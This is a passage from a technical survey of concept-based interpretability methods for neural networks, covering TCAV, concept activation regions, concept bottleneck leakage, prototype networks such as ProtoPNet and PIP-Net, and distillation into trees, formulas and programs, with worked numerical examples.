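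They also question whether a network recognises concepts before classes, as explaining "bathroom" in terms of toilets and bathtubs suggests. In their tests, labelled concepts were often harder to learn than the classes they explained, and this was true of every concept in one explanation of "bathroom". The evidence is indirect, because they trained the concept classifiers on activations from a different network.

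Even accurate labels may not help people much. In a study, 125 participants recognised 72 percent of the concepts present in a picture when the explanation used 8 concepts, and 57 percent when it used 32. With 8 concepts, they predicted the network's output correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people who saw example pictures instead. Results varied so much between participants that the 5-point difference is little or no advantage.

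The choice of layer also matters, because concept vectors in two different layers are unlikely to have the same effect on a trained network. Vectors v₁ and v₂ have the same effect only if f(h + v₁) = f(h) + v₂ for every activation h, where f is the function that the network computes between the layers. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) proved that f must then be the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats with period v₁, which is unlikely in a trained network.

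In a network trained on synthetic pictures of coloured shapes, the TCAV score for "cross" suggested a positive influence on a class in one layer and a negative influence in another, although the concept classifiers were over 93 percent accurate in every layer. Complete disagreement between layers was rare. The researchers computed an agreement score that is 1 if the direction of influence is the same in all layers and 0 if the layers split evenly between positive and negative. The score averaged 0.84 for the shapes network and 0.87 for a network trained on ImageNet, but it was 0.5 or less for 23 percent of the combinations of concept and class in the first network and 14 percent in the second.

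Nicolson and colleagues used the same shapes to study entanglement, where the vector for one concept also represents another. They trained a network on pictures in which only triangles were red, though triangles could also be other colours. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" then became more similar, and "red" received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on stripes and shape. But the network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles, so it probably did not rely on red. The researchers knew that red was irrelevant to the class because they had designed the data. With photographs, the same score would have seemed to show that the network used red.

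Poorly chosen negative examples can distort a concept vector as much as poorly chosen positive ones. For a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, Nicolson and colleagues trained classifiers to produce vectors for medical concepts such as regular and irregular blood vessels. With random pictures as negative examples, the classifiers were only 50 to 65 percent accurate, where guessing gives 50 percent. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 percent when the negative examples were pictures that doctors had labelled as lacking the feature. However, the vector for regular vessels then resembled the one for irregular vessels more than any other, probably because both classifiers had the same negative examples. They concluded that neither set of vectors could give meaningful scores, even though many of the scores were consistent across layers and looked medically plausible.

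### Regions instead of directions

Some of these failures may come from assuming that a concept has a single direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar argue in *Concept Activation Regions* that training does not push a network to arrange its activations this way, because it requires the network to separate classes, not concepts. In their example, a network classifies tigers, lions, cows and zebras, and its last hidden layer places tigers near (1, 1), zebras near (−1, −1), lions near (1, −1) and cows near (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one class from the rest, but no straight line separates the striped animals from the others. TCAV would have no good vector for "striped", although the striped animals form two clear clusters.

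Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore represent a concept by a region. They use a kernel, a function that measures how close two activations are, to train a classifier with a curved boundary. The concept activation region contains the activations that this classifier assigns to the concept. In the example, this region would consist of one area around the tigers and another around the zebras. Rotating the axes does not change the explanation if the kernel depends only on distance. This removes one of the ambiguities from the previous section, but stretching an axis can still change the explanation.

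The new score, TCAR, is the share of a class's examples whose activations lie in the region. In tests on handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, its correlation with the true share of examples that show the concept was 1.00, 0.99 and 0.86, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for the TCAV score. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that TCAR reflects the association between classes and concepts more faithfully than TCAV does.

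However, the two scores measure different things. TCAR does not use the network's output. If every wolf picture shows snow and the classifier can detect it from the activations, the TCAR score of "snow" for "wolf" will be 1 whether or not the network relies on snow. Comparing the scores with how often a concept occurs therefore favours TCAR over a score designed to measure influence. The curved boundary also brings back the problem of overly flexible maps, because the classifier may learn distinctions that the rest of the network never uses.

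A medical example in the same work has this weakness. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer and found that classifiers could recover a tumour's grade from the network's activations with 90 to 100 percent accuracy. They conclude that the network rediscovered the grading system. But doctors compute the grade from two scores that were among the network's inputs, so the classifiers could give the same result if the activations merely preserved those scores.

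### Training units to match labels

Engineers can build labelled concepts into a network instead of searching for them after training. A concept bottleneck model consists of two functions, ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ), in the notation of *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025). The encoder g predicts labelled concepts, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape, from the input, and the classifier f predicts the class from these concepts alone. Training uses labels for both the concepts and the classes. Each concept has its own unit, so a person can correct a wrong concept and see how the class prediction changes.

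A unit can predict its concept correctly and also transmit other information, a problem called information leakage. Take the four animals again, with equal numbers of each and a bottleneck with one unit for "striped". Suppose the unit outputs 0.90 for tigers, 0.97 for zebras, 0.05 for lions and 0.12 for cows. Rounded, these values predict the concept correctly for every animal. But f receives the unrounded values, so it can tell all four animals apart, although the concept should only divide them into two pairs.

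*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures how much a single concept leaks about the class with the formula

CTL = max(0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y)),

where c is the true concept, ĉ the prediction and y the class. H(y) is the uncertainty about the class in bits, and I is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about the other. Four equally common animals give H(y) = 2. The true concept provides 1 bit and the unit's output provides 2, so CTL is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. A similar formula measures how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than the true concepts do.

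*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead defines leakage as how much more accurate a model is than the best possible predictor that sees only the true concepts. In our example, that predictor would be right half the time and the leaking model would always be right, so the leakage is again 0.5. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) gives an extreme case in which the true concepts don't help predict the class, but the model still predicts it accurately.

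*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces the problem to the training objective, which requires each unit to predict its concept but does not stop it from encoding anything else. Rounding the predictions before passing them on removes the leakage in our example, but it also limits the accuracy to 50 percent, because stripes alone cannot distinguish a tiger from a zebra. With real data, a unit's mistakes can still reveal something about the class after rounding. Adding more concepts would improve accuracy, if people know which ones to add and can label them.

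A low leakage score is not sufficient either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs, with one training run each. It reports an average leakage score (CTL) of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.108 for a variant called ProbCBM. Another variant, ECBM, scored only 0.002, but it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concepts do not explain the prediction.

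### Letting a model choose the words

Labelling every pixel by hand is expensive, and a unit whose concept is missing from the list cannot get the right label. Researchers have therefore passed part of the work to other networks. Lee, Lanza and Wermter describe a method called MILAN, by Hernandez and colleagues, that writes a short description of a unit. It takes the set E of image regions that activate the unit most and looks for the description d that maximises

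log P(d | E) − log P(d).

An image-captioning model estimates the probability of the description given the regions, and a language model estimates its probability in general. Subtracting the second term lowers the scores of descriptions that would fit almost anything. Suppose "animal" has a probability of 0.5 given the regions and 0.2 in general, while "striped animal" has 0.2 and 0.01. The ratios are 2.5 and 20, so MILAN would rank "striped animal" higher, even though "animal" is more probable given the regions.

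CLIP-Dissect, by Oikarinen and colleagues, assigns a word to each unit without using labelled regions. It measures the similarity of pictures and texts with CLIP, a model that places both in the same vector space. The method collects the pictures that activate a unit most, compares them with each of the 20,000 most common English words, and chooses the best match.

People still choose the pictures, the word list and the naming model, even though no person decides what each unit means. The naming model's training data also affects the names, because it determines which pictures the model matches with which words. If CLIP and the network under study both associate wolves with snow, CLIP may confirm the wrong name. Both methods also start from the pictures that activate a unit most. A name that fits these pictures may fit few of the others that activate the unit, as with the skyscraper unit,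 so researchers need to test it on weaker activations too. The same applies when researchers name the features of a sparse autoencoder after training, which a later section covers.

Language models can also supply the concepts for a bottleneck. Lee, Lanza and Wermter describe models that take their concepts from the language model GPT-3 or from a database of general knowledge. CLIP turns each word into a vector, and the similarity between this vector and the image's vector measures how strongly the concept is present, so no one has to label the images.

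High accuracy is weak evidence that such a model uses the concepts on its list. A model could classify birds accurately even if its vectors for "beak" and "wing" were random. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) considers image classes that a linear classifier can separate in a d-dimensional space. It proves that the classes very probably remain separable when random vectors replace the concept vectors, once the number of random vectors is proportional to d. The reason is the change of coordinates from the previous section. If z is the image's vector and the rows of a matrix C are the concept vectors, the bottleneck contains Cz. If C has d linearly independent rows, one can recover z exactly from Cz, so the classifier loses no information.

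*Concept Flow Models* proposes arranging the concepts in a tree, with a small set for each decision. A tree with m decisions needs about m times as many random vectors for the same guarantee. This makes it harder to get good accuracy from meaningless vectors with few concepts per decision, but such accuracy still does not show that the vector labelled "beak" measures beaks.

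## Concepts as prototypes

Engineers can also build a network that explains its output with examples instead of words. The network stores prototypes, which are vectors tied to training pictures or parts of them, and classifies a new picture by comparing it with these vectors. *Birds look like cars* (2025), an adversarial analysis of interpretable networks, describes prototype networks and concept bottlenecks in the same notation. Both compute the class from a vector of scores, but in a prototype network each score measures similarity to a prototype, so nobody has to label concepts.

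### How ProtoPNet classifies a picture

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet. It takes the convolutional layers of a network already trained on ImageNet and adds two more. Together, these layers turn a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of vectors, each with 128, 256 or 512 numbers. Each of the 49 vectors represents a patch of the picture. A prototype is a vector of the same length and belongs to one class. For photographs of 200 bird species, Chen and colleagues used ten prototypes per species.

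The network compares each prototype p with all 49 patch vectors z and keeps the highest similarity:

s = max over z of log((‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)).

The small positive number ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. A linear layer then computes a weighted sum of the scores for each class.

Suppose a network distinguishes wolves from huskies with three prototypes and ε = 0.0001, and someone gives it a photograph of a husky in snow. The distances are invented:

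| Prototype | Class | Smallest squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed ear | Wolf | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Snowy ground | Wolf | 0.02 | 3.93 |
| Facial markings | Husky | 0.05 | 3.04 |

If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other, the wolf score is 1.10 + 3.93 = 5.03 and the husky score is 3.04. Converted to probabilities, this gives "wolf" 88 percent, which is wrong. But the explanation reveals the cause, because the largest contribution comes from a patch of snow. Without it, "husky" would win by 3.04 to 1.10. (A real ProtoPNet would have equally many prototypes for both classes.)

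Training has three stages. The first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes to minimise

classification error + λ₁·Clst + λ₂·Sep.

The clustering loss Clst is the smallest squared distance between any patch of a training picture and any prototype of the picture's class, averaged over all pictures. The separation loss Sep is minus the same average for prototypes of other classes. Minimising the sum pulls some patch of each picture towards a prototype of its class and pushes all its patches away from prototypes of other classes. If the husky in snow were a training picture, it would contribute 0.05 to Clst and −0.02 to Sep, so training would push its snow patch and the snow prototype apart. Chen and colleagues intend this to discourage prototypes of things that several classes share. But if snow appears only in the wolf pictures, a snow prototype for the wolf class keeps both losses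 low.

In the second stage, projection, the algorithm replaces each prototype with the closest patch vector from the training pictures of its class. Each prototype is then the vector of a real patch that people can be shown. Chen and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, this step does not change a correct prediction if the prototypes move only a little and the two highest class scores are far enough apart. The guarantee is conservative because, for m prototypes per class, the gap between those scores must be at least 2m·log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that limits the movement. With ten prototypes per class, the gap must exceed 13.8 even if δ is tiny.

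The third stage adjusts the weights of the linear layer. They start at 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for every other class, and a penalty now shrinks the weights for the other classes towards zero.

Chen and colleagues added prototypes to six base networks and tested them on bird photographs, cropped to the bird using boxes supplied with the dataset. The change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 2.9 percentage points to a loss of 3.5. Three of the networks scored 72.7 to 75.7 percent on full photographs, compared with 78.0 to 80.2 percent on cropped ones. ProtoPNet therefore benefits when people mark where the bird is, although it needs no labels for wings or beaks.

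### ProtoTree and PIP-Net

Few people would want to inspect 2,000 prototypes. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) uses fewer, arranged in a decision tree called ProtoTree, in which classes can share prototypes. Each decision node contains one prototype. If the closest patch of the picture is at distance d from that prototype, the node sends a fraction e⁻ᵈ of the picture's weight right and 1 − e⁻ᵈ left. A distance of 0.2 at the first node sends 0.82 of the weight right, and a distance of 1.5 at the next sends 0.22 of that right again, so the leaf at the end of this path has weight 0.82 × 0.22 = 0.18. Each leaf stores a probability for every class, and the prediction is the average of these probabilities across leaves, weighted by the leaf weights.

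A tree of height 9 begins with 2⁹ − 1 = 511 prototypes. Nauta and colleagues remove branches whose leaves barely favour any class, which leaves about 202 prototypes for the bird photographs. They then project these prototypes onto training patches, and accuracy stays at 82.2 percent. Following only the most probable path uses 8.3 prototypes on average and gives the same class as the full tree for 99.9 percent of test pictures.

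ProtoTree was 3 percentage points more accurate than ProtoPNet on photographs of birds, but its base network was larger and had been pretrained on photographs of plants and animals. On photographs of cars, where both designs used networks pretrained on ImageNet, the difference was only 0.5 points.

Sharing prototypes can make them hard to interpret. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with clip-art pictures whose class is "sun or dog". ProtoPNet and ProtoTree encourage pictures of one class to have the same prototypes, so they may learn a single prototype for both the sun and the dog. That prototype would predict the class perfectly, but people wouldn't see what its patches have in common.

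PIP-Net starts learning its prototypes without class labels, through self-supervised learning. Training uses two versions of each picture, altered in ways that people would still consider similar. For each patch, the network computes probabilities over all prototypes, z′ for one version and z″ for the other, and training minimises −log(z′·z″). If both versions give one prototype a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the inner product is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the loss is 0.69. The loss is zero only if the network assigns the patch to the same prototype with probability 1 in both versions. The network could also achieve this by assigning every patch in the collection to one prototype, so a second loss requires each prototype to occur somewhere in every batch of pictures.

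Training then continues with class labels and a linear layer whose weights cannot be negative. A picture that contains none of the prototypes scores near zero for every class, so the network can abstain. For a PIP-Net trained on cats and dogs, Nauta and colleagues chose thresholds that accepted 95 percent of pet photographs. The same thresholds accepted 0.9 percent of car photographs and 12.9 percent of bird photographs.

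They also measured the purity of prototypes. For each one, they took the ten image patches that matched it best and counted how often the same labelled bird part, such as an eye or a wing, was inside. ResNet and ConvNeXt are two kinds of base network:

| Model | Accuracy, birds | Accuracy, cars | Prototypes, birds | Purity, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, ResNet | 79.2% | 86.1% | 2,000 | 0.44 |
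| ProtoTree, ResNet | 82.2% | 86.6% | 202 | 0.13 |
| PIP-Net, ResNet | 82.0% | 86.5% | 731 | 0.63 |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt | 84.3% | 88.2% | 495 | 0.92 |

ProtoTree has the fewest prototypes and by far the lowest purity, which is consistent with the worry about the sun and the dog. PIP-Net has much higher purity, although part of its best result comes from the base network. Before training with class labels, purity was only 0.29 with ResNet and 0.61 with ConvNeXt, so self-supervision alone does not explain the result. Purity also depends on a list of labelled parts, so a prototype for anything bright blue could score low even if everybody recognised it immediately.

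PIP-Net's explanations are also short. On the bird photographs, the ConvNeXt version typically uses four prototypes to support the predicted class, counting only those with a similarity above 0.1, while ProtoPNet shows ten.

### Whether matching patches look alike

*This looks like what?* (2025) lists the usual reasons for considering ProtoPNet interpretable: its last layer is a simple linear model, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data. The first two are true by design, but the third is an empirical claim, because the network measures distances between vectors and its losses don't measure whether two close patches look alike to people.

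Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether a network and people agree on which patches match. They first looked for patches that match for the network but not for people. Given a photograph in which a prototype of a bird's head matched the head, they computed a small change to the pixels that moved the best match elsewhere, for example to the stomach. No pixel value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 255, which was too little for people to see. They tried this on 200 correctly classified photographs, using the five best-matching prototypes for each. At least one match moved in 99.5 percent of the photographs with one base network and 93.0 percent with another.

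The criterion is easy to meet, and such changes can fool ordinary networks too. The experiment shows that a high similarity score doesn't guarantee a visible resemblance, but it doesn't measure how often this mismatch occurs in unaltered photographs. Training on deliberately altered pictures lowered the success rates to 34 and 27 percent, but it also lowered accuracy from 75.8 to 56.3 percent in one network and from 79.6 to 58.8 percent in the other.

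The second experiment is closer to what may happen in practice. Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression, which leaves faint traces, to all pictures of 100 randomly chosen species and left the other 100 species alone. This could happen by accident if the pictures came from different sources. Three networks trained on this collection were 80 to 82 percent accurate on test pictures with the same pattern of compression, but only 45 to 50 percent accurate on the uncompressed originals. In the paper's examples, similarity scores dropped sharply without the compression, although the pictures looked almost the same. A person would have seen a patch of one bird matched with a patch of another, with no sign that compression mattered.

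Compression is a misleading cue, like the snow in the wolf problem, but people can hardly see it. The prototype display helps with snow because snow is visible in the patch. Compressing random training pictures from all species largely closed the accuracy gap, though some odd changes in similarity remained. But engineers can apply this remedy only if they already suspect compression.

### Whether the highlighted patch produces the score

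To display a match, Chen and colleagues enlarge the 7 by 7 grid of similarity scores to the size of the picture and draw the smallest rectangle that contains the highest 5 percent of values. The rectangle shows where on the grid the similarity is highest, but it does not identify the pixels that produced it, because each grid position receives information from a much larger area than its own square.

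Some filters combine each position with its direct neighbours. On a grid of 14 by 14 positions, each 16 pixels wide, one layer of such filters extends the area of the picture that can affect a vector by 16 pixels on either side. Ten layers widen this area by 10 × 32 = 320 pixels, more than the width of the whole picture. The vector at the wolf's ear may therefore contain information about snow in the opposite corner. One can check for this by changing pixels outside the rectangle and seeing whether the score changes.

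Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) call this problem spatial explanation misalignment in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. They propose measures of it and a method that compensates for it in existing models. The problem weakens the snow example above, because a match labelled "pointed ear" could also depend partly on snow. Discarding the snow prototype would then not make the network independent of snow.

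### What people learn from the explanations

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested in *HIVE* whether the explanations help people notice mistakes. They ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each, covering ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two heatmap methods. They left out class names so that participants would have to rely on the explanations.

In one task, participants saw a bird photograph with a single explanation and judged whether the network's prediction was correct. They accepted 73.2 percent of ProtoPNet's correct predictions and 53.6 percent of its wrong ones. For ProtoTree the figures were 66.0 and 62.8 percent, so its explanations hardly helped participants tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

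In a harder task, participants chose the correct prediction from four, each with its own explanation. On pictures that the network had classified correctly, they chose correctly 54.5 percent of the time with ProtoPNet, 33.8 percent with ProtoTree and 71.2 percent with GradCAM, a heatmap method for ordinary networks. Guessing would give 25 percent. The ProtoTree result may be too low or too high, because the main study asked participants to make only the last two decisions in the tree, after pilot participants found the full path overwhelming. Participants in the main study did understand decision trees in general, and answered 86.5 percent of questions about a simple one correctly.

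Kim and colleagues also asked participants how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, these ratings had almost no correlation with the network's scores (0.06). The result for ProtoPNet is less clear. The rank correlations in the two tasks were −0.25 and −0.52, where negative values indicate agreement, but neither was statistically significant (p = 0.49 and 0.12). These p-values are consistent with a sample of about ten pairs of values, which is so small that the test could easily have missed a real relationship.

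The participants were not bird experts, who might notice differences that others miss. Still, they valued the explanations more than their performance justified. On average across all methods, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 points more accurate in low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk ones.

### Which choices remain

Prototypes depend less on human choices than labels do in one respect, because the examples come from the training data and nobody has to name the concepts in advance. Rotating the axes does not change ProtoPNet's matches, an advantage it shares with concept activation regions that depend only on distance. PIP-Net, however, assigns each prototype to a single coordinate, so a rotation would mix its prototypes.

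People still set the number of prototypes, directly in ProtoPNet and through the height of the tree in ProtoTree. PIP-Net needs only an upper limit and drops prototypes that don't help classify pictures. If there are too few prototypes, a single one may represent both the sun and a dog. Several may show the same thing when there are many. Zhu, Fan and colleagues report in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* that prototypes usually focus on repetitive and redundant concepts.

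The size of a patch depends on the grid, which has 7 by 7 positions in ProtoPNet but 26 by 26 or 28 by 28 in PIP-Net. A finer grid might separate an eye from the head around it. The prototypes also depend on the base network, as the purity scores show, and on the data used to train it. In PIP-Net, they depend as well on how engineers alter the pictures, because the network learns to ignore the differences these alterations create. Changing the colours, for example, can make the network less likely to distinguish red wings from brown ones. *ProtoSSL* (2026) extends self-supervised pretraining to prototype models that use projection, and to their transfer to new tasks. Prototypes learned before anyone has chosen the classes should depend less on class labels but more on the pretraining pictures.

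Someone also has to interpret each patch. A patch showing a pointed ear could stand for the ear's shape, grey fur or a sharp edge against the sky, and a single example is even more ambiguous than the sets of examples that Räz discusses. Nauta and colleagues found that ProtoTree sometimes used a green leaf to tell a gray catbird from a black tern, which the training pictures usually show against sky or water. They acknowledge that it is not always clear why the network considers a picture similar to a prototype. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) addresses this by indicating whether, for instance, colour or shape mattered most. This narrows the interpretation, but only among properties chosen in advance.

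Another response is to let users correct the prototypes. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users of PIP-Net often encounter prototypes that lack conceptual clarity, and proposes a version that they can align interactively. This may well make the prototypes easier to understand, but users who want different distinctions may end up with different concepts for the same task, which would reduce agreement between researchers.

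### Networks trained without prototypes

A prototype network reveals little about the concepts in an ordinary network trained for the same task. The clustering and separation losses reshape the activations, so the two networks may rely on different concepts even if they are equally accurate. Poeta and colleagues conclude that prototypes suit only models designed to be explainable, because the network's weights have to include the prototypes.

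The patches that most activate a unit in a trained network can serve as that unit's prototypes. Chen and colleagues object that these patches play no part in the network's computation, so the explanation may be unfaithful to it. Clustering the activations, covered in a later section, faces a similar objection.

An engineer could instead freeze a trained network's convolutional layers and fit only the prototypes and a new linear layer. The patch vectors would then come from the original network, but the decision would come from the new layer. Nauta and colleagues describe a related method by Wong and colleagues, who fit a sparse linear layer to a trained network and then explain the units it uses.

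ProtoTree can also learn from a trained network's class probabilities instead of the correct labels. The resulting tree might agree with the network on nearly every image but still compare patches that the network never compares.

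## Distillation into trees, equations and programs

In distillation, researchers train a readable surrogate, such as a decision tree, a formula or a program, to imitate a network. They run the network on many inputs, record its outputs, and fit the surrogate to these pairs. For example, a ProtoTree can learn from another network's class probabilities. The inputs need no labels, because the network's outputs serve as the targets. The researchers can then measure the surrogate's fidelity, or how closely it matches the network, on new inputs.

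Tree extraction goes back to TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a trained network to build a decision tree. Craven and Shavlik (1995) found in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* that its trees were accurate, comprehensible and had high fidelity to the networks. A tree is easy to follow because each input passes through a short sequence of tests.

### A soft decision tree for handwritten digits

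Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, distilled image classifiers into trees that make graded decisions. Each decision node i has a filter wᵢ, with one weight per pixel, and an offset bᵢ. For a picture x, the node's gate gives the probability of going right:

pᵢ(x) = σ(β(x·wᵢ + bᵢ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If the weighted sum plus the offset is 1.1 and β is 1, the probability is 0.75. Raising β to 3 makes the decision sharper by increasing the probability to 0.96. As in ProtoTree, the probabilities along a path multiply, and each leaf ℓ stores a fixed probability Qₖ for every class k, but the gates depend on weighted sums of pixels instead of distances to prototypes. The tree outputs the class probabilities stored in the leaf that the picture is most likely to reach, so the explanation consists of the filters on a single path. Averaging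 over all leaves is marginally more accurate, but it would make every filter in the tree part of the explanation.

Training minimises the cross entropy between the target probabilities Tₖ and each leaf's probabilities, weighted by the probability P of reaching that leaf:

L(x) = −Σ_ℓ P_ℓ(x) Σₖ Tₖ log Qₖ(ℓ).

Suppose the target for a picture is 0.8 for "3" and 0.2 for "8". A leaf that stores 0.9 and 0.1 has a cross entropy of 0.54, and one that stores 0.1 and 0.9 has 1.86. If the picture reaches them with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, the loss is 0.87. Training can reduce the loss by raising the probability that the picture reaches the first leaf. A penalty also discourages nodes from sending nearly all pictures the same way.

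When Frosst and Hinton distilled a network, they combined its predictions with the correct labels to form the targets. A target of 0.8 and 0.2 contains more information than the label "3", since it indicates that this particular 3 looks somewhat like an 8. The distilled trees were more accurate than trees trained on the labels alone:

| Data | Network | Tree trained on labels | Distilled tree |
|---|---|---|---|
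| Handwritten digits | 99.21% | 94.45% | 96.76% |
| Outcomes of Connect Four games | not reported | 78.63% | 80.60% |
| Letters, described by numerical features | 95.9% (several networks combined) | 78.0% | 81.0% |

These accuracies also limit the possible fidelity. On the digits, the network and the distilled tree must agree on between 96.0 and 97.6 percent of the test pictures. On the letters, they can agree on at most 85.1 percent.

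Some of the filters are easy to interpret. One node near the bottom of a small tree only has to separate 3 from 8, and its filter responds to the two areas where extra strokes would close the open ends of a 3. This does not show that the network detects such strokes. Frosst and Hinton write that the tree "works in a completely different way" from the network, because it applies every filter directly to the pixels, while a network builds features from other features. They wanted a model that people could use instead of the network, and for that purpose the difference doesn't matter.

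A small surrogate can have higher fidelity than a larger one. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, distilled a network that decides how to reconfigure a power grid. A tree with 100 leaves chose the network's preferred action in 78.3 percent of test situations, compared with 63.3 percent for a forest of 100 trees with 190,628 nodes in total. They suspect this happened because they sampled the network's actions at random, according to its probabilities, to create the training data. The forest may have averaged over the inconsistent samples while the small tree learned the most common choices. The tree's agreement rose to 99.9 percent when any of the top three actions counted, but an operator who wants to know why the grid changed needs an explanation of the action the network took.

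### Formulas for the parts of a network

A formula can be much shorter than a tree. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits the data, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of variables and operators. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) made the search easier by fitting separate formulas to the parts of a network. If each of two parts has 10⁹ candidate formulas, searching for both at once would involve 10¹⁸ combinations.

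Their networks predicted the accelerations of particles in simulations. For every pair of particles, a message function φᵉ takes properties such as mass, charge and position and outputs a vector, the message. The network adds up the messages that each particle i receives, and a node function φᵛ computes the acceleration from this sum and the particle's own properties vᵢ:

accelerationᵢ = φᵛ(vᵢ, Σⱼ φᵉ(vᵢ, vⱼ)).

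The researchers chose this layout because forces, like the messages, act between pairs of particles and add up. The network was trained only to predict accelerations correctly, so the messages need not be forces. In the standard version, each message had 100 numbers. A second version penalized the messages' absolute values to make them sparse, and a third allowed only as many numbers as the space had dimensions. For particles connected by springs in two dimensions, linear combinations of the true force components explained 3 percent of the variance in the standard version's largest message components and essentially all of it in the other two.

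Cranmer and colleagues give an argument for why this happens. If the network is correct for any number of particles, φᵛ applied to a sum of messages must equal the sum of φᵛ applied to each message, because accelerations add. φᵛ must therefore be linear in the messages. If each message also has as many components as the force and φᵛ is invertible, each message is a linear transformation of a force, so the forces are identifiable up to a change of coordinates, given the layout and the size of the messages. Sparsity alone was less reliable. For charged particles in two dimensions, the share of variance explained was 95 percent with messages of the right size and 0.4 percent with the sparsity penalty.

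The researchers then took the message component that varied most and recorded 5,000 examples of its inputs and outputs. A genetic algorithm repeatedly altered and recombined formulas, keeping those that were short and accurate. It could use arithmetic, comparisons, powers, exponentials, logarithms and if-then conditions. A formula's complexity is the number of its variables, constants and operators, with some operators counting three times. To choose among the best formulas of each length, Cranmer and colleagues maximised

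score = −Δlog(error) / Δcomplexity,

which measures how much the error falls for each additional unit of complexity. The table shows formulas for an inverse-square force like gravity, where m₂ is the other particle's mass, Δx and Δy are the displacements and r is the distance. The scores follow from the published errors and compare each formula with the one above it.

| Formula for the message | Complexity | Mean error | Score |
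|---|---|---|---|
| −184Δy / r² | 8 | 913.8 | – |
| −142m₂Δy / r³ | 12 | 160.3 | 0.44 |
| (2.78 − 152m₂Δy) / r³ | 14 | 131.4 | 0.10 |
| (31.6Δx − 152m₂Δy) / r³ | 16 | 69.4 | 0.32 |
| (3.61 + 20.9Δx − 154m₂Δy) / r³ | 18 | 42.3 | 0.25 |
| (6.07 + 19.9m₂Δx − 154m₂Δy) / r³ | 20 | 18.4 | 0.42 |
| 0.162 + (5.62 + 20.3m₂Δx − 153m₂Δy) / r³ | 22 | 18.0 | 0.01 |

The rule selects the formula with complexity 12. This formula contains the inverse-square law, because Δy/r³ is the direction Δy/r divided by r², but it omits the horizontal displacement. The formula with complexity 20 includes both displacements, as the true law requires, and its error is almost nine times smaller, but it scores slightly lower. A small change in how the researchers count complexity could therefore change which formula the rule selects.

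They tested eight combinations of force and number of dimensions. The search recovered the force law in all eight when messages had the right size, in six with the sparsity penalty, and in none with the standard network. So success depended on restricting the messages before training.

Cranmer and colleagues also used the method to predict how dense the matter is around clumps of dark matter in a simulated universe. The extracted formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. When they withheld the densest 20 percent of the clumps from training, the network's error was 0.063 on the training clumps and 0.142 on the withheld ones, while the formula's errors were 0.081 and 0.089. The formula therefore predicted the withheld clumps better than the network it came from, but it must also differ from the network on many of them, so it describes the network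 less well there. The researchers had also refitted the formula's constants to the simulation data instead of to the network's outputs.

### Extracting programs

A formula cannot easily describe a network that processes a list step by step, but a program with a loop can. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, developed MIPS, a method that turns small recurrent networks into Python code. A recurrent network reads one element xᵢ at a time, updates a hidden state hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ), and outputs yᵢ = g(hᵢ). MIPS proceeds as follows:

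1. Look for the smallest network that does the task with perfect test accuracy.
2. Simplify its weights without changing what it outputs.
3. Group the hidden states into clusters and replace each cluster with bits or whole numbers.
4. Find the simplest formulas for f and g in terms of these values, and put them into a Python loop.

To simplify a network, MIPS looks for coordinates in which the weights are simple. It can do this because the coordinates can be changed freely, which is also what makes concepts hard to identify. For a network that adds up the last five numbers in a list, the code extracted without this step has lines such as "next_a = -b+c+190" and outputs 483 − d. With it, five variables store the last five numbers and the program outputs their sum. Both programs are correct, but only the simplified one has a variable for "the number two steps back".

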